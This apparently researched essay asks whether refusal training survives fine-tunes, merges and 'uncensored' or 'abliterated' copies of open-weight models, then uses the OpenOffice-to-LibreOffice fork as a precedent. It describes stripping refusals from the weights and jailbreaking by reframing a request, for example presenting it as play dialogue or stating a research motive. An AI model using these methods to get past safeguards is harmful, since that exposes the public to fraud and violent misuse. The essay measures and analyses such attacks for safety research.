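# Does safety training survive community forks of open-weight AI models? The OpenOffice-to-LibreOffice split as a precedent

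## What a fork is and what safety training is

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change, because its weights, the numbers set during training, are public. Large developers also give their models safety training, which teaches them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Someone who alters the weights can publish the result under a new name, and that version may still refuse those requests, refuse them less reliably or not refuse them at all. Programmers have long copied one another's software projects and developed the copies independently, which is called forking. Much of the OpenOffice.org community did this in 2010 when it started LibreOffice.

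Altered copies are a large part of what people run. Hugging Face (2026), whose website is the largest public library of models, reported that developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for about 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. The individuals and small groups among them mostly compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. For Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its count had reached 151,448 by August, according to Constellation Research, with roughly 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that same month that there were more than 300,000. These totals must differ partly because the definitions of a derivative differ, which is one reason to define the terms early.

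The maker cannot recall any of these copies. By contrast, a company that serves a closed model through its own website or programming interface can update, restrict or withdraw it, as *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability.

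### Forks and other copies

A fork is an independent continuation of a project that starts from a copy of its work. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) uses a stricter definition, counting a project as a fork only if it had a new name, a branch of the original's code, its own infrastructure (website, version control, mailing lists) and a developer community separate from the original's. The last requirement is the most important. It excludes Wireshark, a network-analysis program that looks like a fork of Ethereal but is the same project, renamed by the same people after trademark trouble. The communities have to be separate only after the split, since in a case like LibreOffice many of the new project's developers came from the old one.

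A mirror is an unchanged copy on another server. GitHub, the main site for hosting program code, has blurred the distinction between mirrors and forks. Its "fork" function makes a public copy of any project, and people often use it to bookmark something or to prepare a small contribution. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, call the copies that people make in order to contribute "social forks" and keep "hard fork" for a separate line of development. They found 15,306 hard forks on GitHub, few compared with the total number of copies there. Many hard forks began as social forks and became separate projects without anyone planning it.

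A patch set is a collection of changes that someone reapplies to each new release of the original. Linux distributions package a lot of software this way. In MariaDB's *The Concepts of Forking*, Michael Widenius, who created both the MySQL database and its fork MariaDB, counts even this as a fork, of a "no-changes" kind. But a patch set depends on the original, and when the original stops, there is nothing new to patch. Widenius similarly argues that any fork of a stagnating project must eventually become independent or die with it.

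Python 3, a new version by the same owner, fails the test of a separate community because nobody outside had taken over a copy. It broke with Python 2 more sharply than many forks break with their originals, and Widenius lists it as an "internal fork", while conceding that it is not a fork in licence terms.

LibreOffice counts as a fork under all of these schemes. Robles and González-Barahona classify it as a fork whose founders wanted more community-driven development, and Zhou and colleagues list it among the well-known hard forks. Widenius calls it a "compatibility fork", whose developers merge selected patches from the original and rewrite what they dislike, but still aim to stay compatible.

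Most altered AI models would not pass the strict test for a fork. They have a new name and a copy of the original's weights, but they are often hosted on the same website as the original, and the "community" behind one may be a single account. "Derivative" is a safer word because it covers any model made by changing, combining, compressing or imitating a released one. The original program or model is called the "upstream".

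### Open weights and open source

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes open weights as the final parameters of a trained network, without the training code or data. Developers may disclose part of what the data contained, or nothing. For a model to count as open source AI, the Initiative also requires the training code, full details of the data, and the data itself where the law allows. Users are then free to use, study, modify and share the system, and have the materials to do so properly.

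The reasoning goes back to a rule, quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that an ordinary program must come with source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". For an office suite, that form is clearly the text that programmers write and edit, and anyone who copies it can in principle change anything. The preferred form is less obvious for a neural network, because someone who has only the weights can run the model and train it further but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

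Outsiders can change a model's safety behaviour a great deal with the weights alone, although the Initiative may be right to conclude that open weights limit them to "superficial fine-tuning rather than in-depth improvements". Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 models that outsiders had modified to weaken their safeguards. These models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, against 19.2% for unmodified models.

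### The kinds of derivative

- A fine-tune is a copy that someone has trained further on selected examples, so that its weights change.
- A merge is a model that someone has made by combining the weights of two or more models.
- A quantised copy stores the weights with fewer bits each, so that the model fits on a smaller machine.
- A distilled model is one that someone has trained on the outputs of another model, often to make a small model behave like a large one.
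- A stripped model is a derivative whose maker removed the refusals on purpose, usually under the label "uncensored" or "abliterated".

In the simplest kind of merge, each weight in the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in its two parents, α·a + (1 − α)·b, and the person merging only has to choose α. If α is 0.5, parent weights of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.4. *Model Merging* (2026) describes users doing this on consumer hardware and puts the share of merges on one Hugging Face leaderboard at roughly 30%.

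People quantise models mainly to save memory. A model with 14 billion weights needs about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which requires a specialist machine, but only about 7 at 4 bits, which fits on a good home computer. Accounts that only repackage models in this way are redistributors. They do not set out to change how the model behaves, though rounding the weights can still do so.

Distillation differs from other ways of adapting a model because the new model need not contain any of the original's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights, so a distilled model may not qualify. The closest equivalent in software is what Robles and González-Barahona call a clone, a program that someone has written to mimic another, perhaps just by watching how it behaves.

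"Stripped" describes a purpose, so it overlaps with the rest of the list. A maker can strip a model by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance or by editing the weights directly, and others can then merge or quantise the result. This makes stripped models hard to count. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site's guide to the description files that accompany models, lists four relationships between a model and its base: finetune, adapter (a small file of extra weights that works on top of the original), merge and quantized. None of these labels shows whether the refusals remain, so Sokhansanj had to search names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "unfilter", and found 8,608 repositories. The search would have missed a stripped model with a bland name and description.

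Derivatives also have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 of them, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies, were made directly from IBM's model. The other 128 descended from two of those fine-tunes, so they started with whatever changes the two had made to the model's refusals. The paper also finds that related models resemble each other, but it measures this in their descriptions and tags, so the finding isn't evidence about behaviour.

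### Safety fine-tuning and refusal

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. This stage teaches it little about when to refuse requests. Safety fine-tuning comes afterwards and teaches the model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. Sokhansanj describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its scores are used to train the first model further. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and adjusts the first model's weights directly from the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

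Suppose a user asks for a one-star review falsely claiming that a rival's bakery gave them food poisoning. The model refuses and offers to help write an honest review instead. During training, a human judge would have compared a refusal like this with an answer that supplied the fake review, and marked the refusal as better. Each such comparison changes the weights slightly, until the model tends to refuse similar requests that weren't in its training. Because this tendency is stored in the weights, anyone who copies the weights file copies the tendency too, and can remove it with further training.

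Stripping a model differs from jailbreaking it, which leaves the weights unchanged. In a jailbreak, the user words the request so that the model complies, perhaps by presenting the fake review as dialogue for a play. The next user has to find a trick too, whereas a stripped model writes the review for anyone who asks.

### How to measure what a copy has kept

Testers send a model a fixed set of requests and grade the answers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the compliance rate is the share it carries out. Over-refusal is declining harmless or legitimate requests, such as a question about how bakeries prevent food poisoning. Testers need a separate set of harmless requests to detect it.

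A model's measured refusal rate depends on how the requests are worded and how the answers are graded. For the pilot described in *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15% they opened with a warning or a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so a grader who looked only at the opening words could have reported a refusal rate of 72%. When the testers changed the stated motive from causing harm to research and left the technical content alone, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Refusal rates for an original model and its derivative are therefore comparable only if both models took the same test under the same grader.

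Given such a pair of results, the share of refusals kept is

share kept = refusal rate of the derivative ÷ refusal rate of the original.

If an original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and a fine-tune of it refuses 60, the fine-tune has kept 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, of the original's refusal rate. This ratio is useful because different makers' models start with very different refusal rates, and a derivative should not be marked down for a low rate it inherited. But the ratio doesn't show how many harmful requests the derivative lets through. If another original refuses only 40 of 100 requests and its derivative refuses 30, the share kept is again 75%, but this derivative lets 70 harmful requests through, compared with 40 for the first.

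"Kept" is also slightly imprecise, because the formula compares totals. The 60 refusals need not all be among the original 80, and a derivative that someone has made stricter can score above 100%. A useless model that refuses everything can also score above 100%, so the figure needs an over-refusal rate beside it.

Sokhansanj's averages give a rough first estimate of the measure. If every answer that did not comply was a refusal, the unmodified models refused 80.8% of the requests and the modified ones refused 20.0%, so the share of refusals kept was about 25%. This estimate compares the averages of two groups of models, and partial answers would change it.

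LibreOffice is a possible precedent because its founders, like people who fork open-weight models, took a complete public copy of someone else's work and developed it outside the owner's control. The split happened more than fifteen years ago, long enough to see which of the original's features and protections carried over and which people had to rebuild.

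## How OpenOffice.org split, and which features the successors kept

OpenOffice.org began as StarOffice, a commercial office suite that the German company Star Division started developing in 1985. The American computer maker Sun Microsystems bought Star Division in August 1999 for $59.5 million. On 13 October 2000 Sun published the source code and opened the project to outsiders under the name OpenOffice.org. Sun continued to sell StarOffice, now built from the same code.

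Sun led the project for almost ten years, and outside programmers complained that Sun was slow to accept their work. Oracle completed its purchase of Sun on 27 January 2010 and cut the number of developers on the suite. Gamalielsson and Lundell (2013) interviewed twelve members of the LibreOffice project for *Sustainability of Open Source software communities beyond a fork* and heard about bureaucracy, a lack of influence and one company's dominance. One interviewee had tried to submit changes to OpenOffice.org and given up. All twelve were active in the fork, so their account of the original is one-sided.

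On 28 September 2010 a group of leading volunteers announced The Document Foundation (TDF) and released a beta version of LibreOffice. Their announcement, *OpenOffice.org community members launch the Document Foundation* (2010), described the move as a change in the structure of the existing project. The volunteers invited Oracle to join and to donate the OpenOffice.org name, and chose "LibreOffice" as the name until Oracle decided. Oracle did not join, and in October it told members of the project's community council who were involved with TDF to step down. The first stable LibreOffice, numbered 3.3 like the OpenOffice.org version it came from, appeared on 25 January 2011.

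Oracle ended the commercial edition on 15 April 2011, laid off the remaining team and never said why. On 1 June it donated the project to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. IBM, which had built its own office suite from the code, seems to have preferred this outcome. Apache's volunteers and IBM's programmers then had to check who owned each part of the code and remove any parts whose licence Apache did not accept. Their first release, Apache OpenOffice 3.4, came out on 8 May 2012.

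OpenOffice.org has two successors, which makes it a better case to study than most forks. Both started from nearly the same code, so most of their differences today come from what people did with it afterwards.

### What LibreOffice started with

LibreOffice's founders copied the whole OpenOffice.org program, including its source code, menus and dialogs, translations, and build system (the scripts that turn source code into an installable program). They didn't need Oracle's help to do this. On the first day, LibreOffice would have looked roughly the same to OpenOffice.org users as the program they already knew.

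Their documents opened too, because the file format was an open standard that any programmer could write software to read. Sun had submitted it to OASIS, an industry standards body, in 2002, and it became the OpenDocument standard in 2005 and an international (ISO) standard in 2006. Both successors still use it as their default format, and it is probably OpenOffice.org's most durable legacy.

Extensions, which are add-ons that outside developers write, connect to the suite through a programming interface. LibreOffice had the same interface, so existing extensions could generally run in it. The founders could not copy the extension catalogue along with the code, because it was a separate website. It listed more than 650 extensions in April 2011. LibreOffice's developers set up their own catalogue.

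Translations are easy to copy but go out of date quickly, because every new menu item must be translated into every language. OpenOffice.org 3.3 was available in 121 languages. Many of the people behind those translations joined the fork at the start. Its announcement quotes the former maintainer of the French project, the head of the confederation of language projects, and groups from Brazil and Norway. LibreOffice is now available in 120 languages. Apache OpenOffice, the other successor, came out in 15 languages in 2012 and has 41 today. The loss of translators to LibreOffice probably explains part of the gap.

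LibreOffice also started with features that OpenOffice.org had never had, most of them from a project called Go-oo. Go-oo grew out of ooo-build, a set of patches that Ximian, a Linux software company, began to maintain in 2003 under the programmer Michael Meeks. The patches made OpenOffice.org easier to build on Linux and included improvements that Sun had not accepted. In 2007 Novell, which had bought Ximian, turned the patch set into a separate version called Go-oo, with its own features and looser rules for contributors. Several Linux distributions already shipped the patched program instead of Sun's, often under the OpenOffice.org name.

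Some free-software advocates distrusted Go-oo because, like OpenOffice.org, it depended on a single company. LibreOffice's independent foundation removed that objection, and the Go-oo developers merged their changes into LibreOffice and stopped publishing their own version. As a result, LibreOffice 3.3 could open SVG drawings and Microsoft Works documents, which OpenOffice.org 3.3 could not. It could also save files in the newer Microsoft Office formats, such as .docx, which Apache OpenOffice still can only read.

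Some of the fork's founders had been patching, building and shipping OpenOffice.org since 2003, seven years before the split. The fork therefore began with people who were already familiar with the program's several million lines of code.

### Who moved

Developers who understand the code do not automatically move to a fork. To find out how many did, Gamalielsson and Lundell matched names across the change logs of OpenOffice.org, LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice up to May 2013, 33 months after the fork. They measured contributions in commits, which are single recorded changes to the code, and a committer is anyone who made at least one.

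OpenOffice.org had 209 committers. Of these, 75 also committed to LibreOffice, one committed only to Apache OpenOffice, and 133 committed to neither. Although the 75 LibreOffice contributors were only 36% of the committers, they had made about 94% of OpenOffice.org's commits. The 133 who committed to neither successor had made only 6.1%, and many of them may have stopped years before the split.

That second figure overstates how much experience moved to LibreOffice, because it counts even a person who made two commits there and left. The most active of these committers had made 89,931 commits to OpenOffice.org, nearly a third of the project's total, and made two to LibreOffice. The six most active made only 0.4% of all their commits in LibreOffice. Commit totals this large probably include other people's work that these committers merged in.

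In a stricter count from the same study, Gamalielsson and Lundell found 66 people who stopped committing to OpenOffice.org and then started on LibreOffice. They made 58.7% of LibreOffice's commits. Another 553 people, 86% of LibreOffice's 645 committers, had worked on neither of the other projects and made 37.2%. On average, the people who moved made about 570 commits each and the newcomers made 43. During its first three years, the fork relied mainly on a few dozen experienced developers, while many more new people tried contributing. Roughly 20 new committers arrived each month, and more than half of all committers made five commits or fewer.

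LibreOffice's developers recruited newcomers by publishing a list of "Easy Hacks", small jobs for people who did not know the code, and assigning mentors to help them. Between 100 and 150 committers were active at any time, compared with around 50 in the later years under Sun.

Apache OpenOffice had 43 committers over its first two years, and the number of active committers halved during the second year. Eight people who had also worked on OpenOffice.org and LibreOffice made 41.3% of its commits. Its late start hurt it, because for several months in 2011 there was no OpenOffice.org project, and anyone who wanted to keep working on the program could contribute only to LibreOffice. But Gamalielsson and Lundell note that developers kept contributing to LibreOffice after Apache's version opened in August 2011.

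### What LibreOffice's developers changed and dropped

Much of the early work on LibreOffice was cleaning up the code, which dated back to the 1980s and had many comments in German. By version 4.0, in February 2013, volunteers had translated about 25,000 lines of comments into English, deleted unused code and replaced outdated tools. These jobs suited beginners, and one of the people Gamalielsson and Lundell interviewed said that "cleaning up ugly things is socially rewarding". Users would have noticed little of this work, but it made the program easier to change.

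The developers also reduced the suite's dependence on Java, a programming language whose programs need separate software to run. For example, they used Python to rewrite the assistants that create letters, faxes and agendas. However, the database program, Base, can still use a database engine written in Java, and three formats for old handheld computers still need Java.

File filters, the parts of the program that read and write other programs' formats, show how the developers decided what to keep:

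- LibreOffice 4.0 dropped the filters for StarOffice's own old documents, which had come with the code from Star Division. Version 5.3 brought most of them back in 2017, using a newly written library. The filter for old StarOffice formulas did not return.
- Version 4.0 also lost the ability to save files for the Word and Excel versions of the mid-1990s, though it can still open them.
- Export to Adobe Flash ended after version 6.4 because Adobe was abandoning Flash.
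- New filters opened Microsoft Visio drawings from version 3.5, Microsoft Publisher files from 4.0 and Apple Keynote presentations from 5.0. Version 26.2 added Markdown, a simple text format.

LibreOffice users with StarOffice documents from the 1990s lost support for them for four years because the old code was a burden to maintain. They got it back only because someone wrote a replacement. Apache's developers dropped WordPerfect import because it relied on a library under a copyleft licence. In both projects, then, some features in the copied code were missing from the program a few years later.

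LibreOffice also changed its release schedule. Its developers publish a major version every six months, whether or not a particular feature is ready, and smaller versions with fixes in between. Apache's developers release a version when they consider it ready. LibreOffice's version numbers now give the year and month, so 26.8 is the version of August 2026. That version improved the tabbed interface and support for the world's writing systems, according to *LibreOffice project and community recap* (Saunders, 2026).

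### The two programs in 2026

The two have moved far apart since 2012.

| | LibreOffice | Apache OpenOffice |
|---|---|---|
| First stable release | 25 January 2011 | 8 May 2012 |
| Latest release (early December 2026) | 26.8.3, 12 November 2026 | 4.1.17, 14 October 2026 |
| Last major feature release | 26.8, August 2026 | 4.1, April 2014 |
| Languages | 120 | 41 |
| Saves .docx files | Yes | No |

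November 2026 was a typical month for LibreOffice. Saunders lists a last set of fixes for the 26.2 series, about 45 fixes for the 26.8 series and the first test version of 27.2. Apache OpenOffice has had only small updates for twelve years. Version 4.1.16, from November 2025, was a security release with other bug fixes and "little enhancements", according to the project's own notes.

TDF counted 297 developers and 11,676 commits to LibreOffice between October 2025 and September 2026. *State of the Project* (Vignoli, 2026) breaks these down by employer. Volunteers made up 77% of the developers and contributed 22% of the commits. Eleven foundation employees contributed 41%, and 58 people from seven companies contributed the other 37%. The community owns LibreOffice and most of its developers are volunteers, but 69 paid people made more than three quarters of the commits.

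Apache OpenOffice once had paid programmers as well, and IBM employees did most of the work in its early years. Between March 2014 and March 2015 the project had just sixteen developers. The four most active worked for IBM, which was already withdrawing. From October 2014 to July 2015 the project had no release manager, the person who assembles and publishes new versions. In January 2015 it reported that it was short of experienced developers and mentors to train new ones. LibreOffice is less exposed to this kind of loss because donors and several companies fund it, and no single one of them can end it by leaving.

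Many people kept using Apache OpenOffice anyway, and it looked and worked much as it always had. Downloads peaked in 2013 at nearly 148,000 a day, after most Linux distributions had already switched to LibreOffice, and were still around 50,000 a day in 2019 and 2020. LibreOffice 26.8 had 9.4 million downloads in its first eight weeks, according to Saunders, or about 168,000 a day. The familiar name, which Oracle gave to Apache, presumably accounts for some of Apache's downloads.

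### Old flaws in the copied code

An office program keeps working after its developers leave, and Apache OpenOffice still opens documents and prints letters. But it becomes less secure, because people keep finding security flaws in old code and somebody has to fix each one. Apache OpenOffice and LibreOffice share much of that code, so the dates of their fixes show how much maintenance matters for security.

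In April 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw in the filter that LibreOffice and OpenOffice used to open files from Hangul, a Korean word processor. A malicious document could use the flaw to run an attacker's code on the reader's computer. LibreOffice's developers had already published fixed versions. Apache had nobody available to produce a release, so it published a workaround and left the flawed version of OpenOffice on its download page. It released a fixed version in October.

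OpenOffice later fell further behind LibreOffice in removing flaws. In May 2021 someone reported a flaw to the Apache project in the filter for dBase, an old database format, and a fix followed in October. LibreOffice had not had the flaw since 2014. In November 2025 Apache's developers fixed another flaw that had been gone from LibreOffice since May 2023. In March 2026 the Apache Software Foundation's own security team rated OpenOffice "red", its term for a project in trouble, because known flaws had gone unfixed for more than a year.

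These cases are not a fair sample, because they became known through Apache's lateness, and a flaw that Apache fixed first would have attracted less attention. LibreOffice's programmers may also have removed some flaws while tidying the code, without realising they were dangerous. But that would still be a benefit of maintenance, and the warnings from Apache's security team do not depend on a comparison with LibreOffice.

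The most recent case concerns a safety feature. Documents can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks, and criminals have long used them to spread malicious software. OpenOffice.org therefore had settings that blocked macros or warned the user before running them, and both successors copied these settings with the rest of the code. *LibreOffice and OpenOffice Flaws Let Malicious Spreadsheets Run Code Without Macro Warnings* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that a spreadsheet could get around the warning in both programs and run Java code if Java was switched on. Since both programs had the problem, it very likely dates from before the split.

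LibreOffice users who were up to date already had the fix. The Japanese software site 窓の杜 (2026) noted in *「LibreOffice」で6件の脆弱性修正、「Apache OpenOffice」共通の問題にも先んじて対処* that version 26.8 had included it since its first release in August. Apache disclosed the flaw on 3 October, and two days later CERT-FR, the French government's computer security team, advised users in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenOffice* that every version before 4.1.17 was affected. If the 14 October release date for 4.1.17 is right, the flaw was public for eleven days before ordinary OpenOffice users could install the fix.

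Version 4.1.17 fixed thirteen flaws, far more than usual. Apache OpenOffice's own list shows only one fix each for versions 4.1.6, 4.1.7, 4.1.8 and 4.1.10. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026), in *В Apache OpenOffice 4.1.17 устранены уязвимости, допускающие выполнение кода*, described the Java flaw as critical and counted six others in the code that handles Word, PDF and other files. So developers are still working on the program, if slowly.

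LibreOffice has many flaws too. Its *Security Advisories* describe a further batch that its developers disclosed on 16 November 2026. Two of them again involved the macro settings. A document could come with its own keyboard shortcuts and menus, and a user who used one of these could start a macro that the settings should have blocked. Web pages opened in the word processor could also run macros without a check. Anthropic found both flaws, and several others, by using its Claude models to search open-source programs for weaknesses, and the security company Ada Logics confirmed the results.

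Several of these flaws were in features that OpenOffice.org already had, so the copied safeguard may have had unreported gaps for sixteen years or more. AI systems now find such gaps quickly, which creates more work for maintainers. For LibreOffice, much of that work falls to Caolán McNamara, a programmer at Collabora, which sells LibreOffice support. He wrote the fixes for both macro flaws and for most of the others in the batch.

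## Which governance commitments, licences and rights survived the split

LibreOffice's founders could copy OpenOffice.org's code because its licence allowed it. But Sun, and later Oracle, held the copyright and the name and made the final decisions about how to run the project. Sun had also promised volunteers that an independent foundation would one day take over. After 2010, some of these arrangements stayed the same and others changed completely.

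| | Under Sun and Oracle | At the fork | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | LGPL | LGPL, because only Oracle could change it | LibreOffice: mainly MPL. OpenOffice: Apache License |
| Copyright | Contributors shared it with the company | Contributors kept their own | LibreOffice contributors still keep their own |
| Name | The company owned it | Oracle kept it | Apache owns "OpenOffice" and TDF owns "LibreOffice" |
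| Control | The company, with an advisory council | A steering committee of volunteers | LibreOffice: a board that contributors elect, though its term ran out in February |

### The licence

Sun published OpenOffice.org under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). Anyone who received the program could copy it, change it and pass it on, but anyone who distributed a changed version had to offer its source code under the same licence, a condition called copyleft. Until 2005, Sun also offered a looser licence, which IBM used to build a closed office suite from the code.

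In 2008 Sun moved OpenOffice to version 3 of the LGPL, which grants rights that are irrevocable for anyone who meets its conditions. Oracle therefore had no legal means of stopping the fork. It could have released later versions on other terms, but the copy that LibreOffice started from would have remained under the LGPL.

The founders also had to keep to the LGPL. They could add to the code, but only Oracle, as the copyright owner, could relicense the existing code. Oracle could take LibreOffice's additions under the LGPL, but it would not have owned them, so it could no longer have sold the whole suite on closed terms. So even in the first months, code moved easily only from the original to the fork.

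In 2011 Oracle gave the OpenOffice code to the Apache Software Foundation, which published it under the Apache License 2.0, a permissive licence that many open-weight models also use. This changed LibreOffice's position, because anyone who reuses Apache-licensed code may publish their own version on other terms or keep its source code secret. They must still keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed.

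LibreOffice's developers wanted to use the Mozilla Public License (MPL), a copyleft licence from the makers of the Firefox browser. They had been asking contributors to license new work under both the LGPL and the MPL, but Oracle had never offered the old code under the MPL. In 2012 they began to rebase LibreOffice on Apache's copy of the old code, which meant taking the Apache-licensed version as the legal starting point and reapplying LibreOffice's own changes. Apache's terms allowed them to include the old code in a program under the MPL, and contributors had already agreed to license their new code that way. They released LibreOffice 4.0 under both the MPL and the LGPL in February 2013.

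The MPL's copyleft applies file by file. A company that distributes a changed LibreOffice file must publish that file, but it can add separate files on any terms, including closed ones. This suits companies that sell products based on LibreOffice, but it slightly weakens the copyleft.

LibreOffice's developers can now use any code from Apache OpenOffice. In 2013, for example, they adopted a sidebar of formatting tools that IBM had written for its own suite and given to Apache. Apache's developers can use LibreOffice code only if its author also offers it under the Apache License, because Apache's policy keeps copyleft source code out of its releases.

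The licence restriction probably harms OpenOffice's security more than its features. When LibreOffice's programmers fix an old flaw in both programs, Apache's programmers can read the fix, but they must ask for permission to use it or write their own. This adds to the delays in fixing OpenOffice, though Apache's shortage of people explains more of them.

### Who owns the code

Sun accepted code only from people who signed a joint copyright assignment. Both Sun and the contributor could then use the work as they wished, including publishing it under another licence. Sun relied on this to include volunteers' code in StarOffice, which it sold as a closed-source product. It also licensed the code privately to IBM, which could then build later versions of its Lotus Symphony suite without publishing its changes.

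TDF does not require contributors to assign their copyright. They keep it and license their work to everyone on the same terms. TDF has no special rights in their code, so it could not make a private deal like Sun's with IBM. Oracle gained ownership of the code when it bought Sun, but a company that gained control of TDF would not.

The disadvantage is that nobody can easily change the licence again. TDF would need the authors' permission for any change that the present licences do not allow, and LibreOffice already had 645 committers by May 2013. Sun's assignments had avoided this problem by giving one company the rights to nearly all the old code. Oracle could therefore relicense that code in a single step, which let LibreOffice move to the MPL even though its developers had refused to continue the assignments.

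### The name

An open-source licence normally gives no right to the program's name. The journalist Bruce Byfield noted in his October 2010 column *The Cold War Between OpenOffice.org and LibreOffice* that Oracle had declined the founders' invitation to join TDF. In 2011, Oracle gave the OpenOffice.org name to Apache, and the fork's temporary name, "LibreOffice", became permanent.

The volunteers' clearest loss was the name "OpenOffice", which they had spent ten years promoting. Many users went on downloading Apache's version long after most of the developers had left. The Brazilian volunteers lost less because another company already owned "OpenOffice" in Brazil, so they had called the program BrOffice. Their organisation joined TDF in December 2010.

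TDF owns the LibreOffice trademark. The summary of *The foundation behind LibreOffice*, a September 2026 talk by TDF's executive director, Florian Effenberger, describes TDF as a trustee for the community's trademarks, domains and donations. Anyone can still sell a product based on the code under another name. Use of the LibreOffice name later became one cause of TDF's dispute with its largest corporate contributor.

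### Sun's promise of a foundation

The Document Foundation (2010) announced that it would "fulfil the promise of independence written in the original charter". Sun had made such a promise in 2000, when it announced OpenOffice.org and said that a neutral foundation would run the project. It put forward a more detailed proposal in 2001 but never created the foundation, although volunteers repeatedly asked for it.

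OpenOffice had a Community Council, on which volunteers sat alongside company employees. The council could discuss the project's direction, but the company paid most of the programmers and owned the assets. In October 2010 Oracle's representatives asked the members who had joined The Document Foundation to leave the council because of a conflict of interest. Their departure left only Oracle employees on the council. Soon afterwards, 33 contributors announced that they were moving to LibreOffice because Oracle showed no sign, they wrote, of changing how it organised and managed the project.

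Oracle's argument had some merit, because TDF was publishing a rival version of the program and its supporters could hardly advise both projects impartially. But Oracle could have removed the conflict by accepting the invitation to join TDF, and it had no plan of its own for an independent foundation.

The founders also had reasons that had little to do with the old promise. In *A brief history of LibreOffice*, Vignoli recalls that when Oracle announced its purchase of Sun in April 2009, he expected it to abandon the suite. French and German volunteers began work on a fork in early 2010, together with independent developers and some from the Linux company SUSE. They settled the last details in Budapest during the OpenOffice.org conference. Volunteers had put up with the broken promise for nine years, and they acted on it when the project got an owner they trusted less.

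Byfield suspected a takeover by another group and thought TDF was "simply Go-OO reborn", since many of the same people were involved and Novell had funded Go-oo. Readers replied under his column that many of the founders had no connection with Novell or Go-oo, and that people had wanted a foundation long before Oracle's purchase. These points are compatible, because the Go-oo developers supplied much of the technical experience, while people from the language projects had long wanted independence.

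Sun had promised a foundation for OpenOffice.org, and TDF may not be the only one that fulfilled that promise. Oracle gave the code and the name to Apache, which is also an independent non-profit, so Oracle arguably kept Sun's promise eleven years late. The fork may have pushed Oracle towards this, although Simon Phipps, a former Sun executive who later joined TDF's board, argued that Oracle did not expect enough profit from the suite. TDF came first and attracted most of the active community, but it started without the name or the copyright.

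### What TDF's statutes guarantee

TDF began as a steering committee without a legal identity. In February 2011 its founders asked the public for the €50,000 they needed to create a German foundation, and raised it in eight days. Registration took another year because, according to Vignoli, the founders wanted to make contributors members of the foundation. German law had no provision for this, so they had to revise the statutes several times before the Berlin authorities registered TDF on 17 February 2012.

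The founders had also published a manifesto that committed them to free access to office software, support for people's own languages, open file formats and an open development process. These commitments have mostly held. LibreOffice remains free to download, for instance, though TDF also sells it in app stores.

A manifesto is still only a statement of intent, as Sun's promise was. The statutes of The Document Foundation are binding, and in their 2012 version they include these rules:

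- Anyone who has done more than three months of significant work, including translation or testing, can apply for a free one-year membership. Members are called trustees.
- The trustees elect a board of seven directors every two years by proportional representation.
- No more than a third of the directors may work for the same organisation, which means at most two of the seven.
- The board must publish its decisions and the minutes of its meetings, and may keep matters confidential only in exceptional cases.
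- If 30% of the trustees file a complaint and the board does not resolve it, the same proportion can demand a vote on electing a new board.
- A fundamental change to the statutes requires a unanimous board, a majority of all trustees and the approval of Berlin's foundation regulator.

TDF had 139 trustees in April 2025, so 42 of them were enough to file a complaint. OpenOffice.org's volunteers had no comparable power over Sun. If TDF closes or loses its charitable status, its assets must go to another free-software charity, so no company can buy them as Oracle bought Sun's.

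In September 2026, Vignoli's *Today, we are celebrating sixteen years of LibreOffice's independence* credited this model with keeping the project out of any single company's control. LibreOffice has been independent for longer than Sun ran OpenOffice.org. But by then TDF had excluded its largest corporate contributor from membership, and the two sides disagreed about whether TDF had protected its independence or broken its own rules.

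### The dispute with Collabora

Collabora took over SUSE's LibreOffice business, including its developers, in 2013. It sells support and products based on the suite, so it needs to offer customers something the free version does not. This has caused repeated conflict. In 2020 Collabora moved its work on the browser version, LibreOffice Online, to its own product, Collabora Online. TDF froze LibreOffice Online in 2022 and recently revived it, which Collabora regards as competition from a charity it has supported.

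Another disagreement concerned TDF's plan to employ its own programmers. Jan Holesovsky, a Collabora employee, resigned from TDF's board in November 2022 after ten months. Holesovsky (2022) wrote in *Resigning from the Membership and from the Board of Directors* that he had sought a "balanced" plan for hiring the programmers. He had also wanted a contract to improve the project's translation software, but it remained unsigned despite strong support on the board.

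The most serious dispute is about decisions by earlier boards, particularly around the end of 2021 and the first half of 2022. *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* (Brockmeier, 2026), an article for the Linux news site LWN, sets out both sides. TDF had awarded paid development contracts to companies whose representatives sat on its board, and had let companies use the LibreOffice trademark for free when they sold the suite in Apple's and Microsoft's app stores. Two directors, Michael Meeks and Cor Nouws, worked for Collabora, and a third, Thorsten Behrens, ran another company that had received a trademark licence. With two directors from Collabora, the board was within the one-third limit, so the limit did not prevent the problem.

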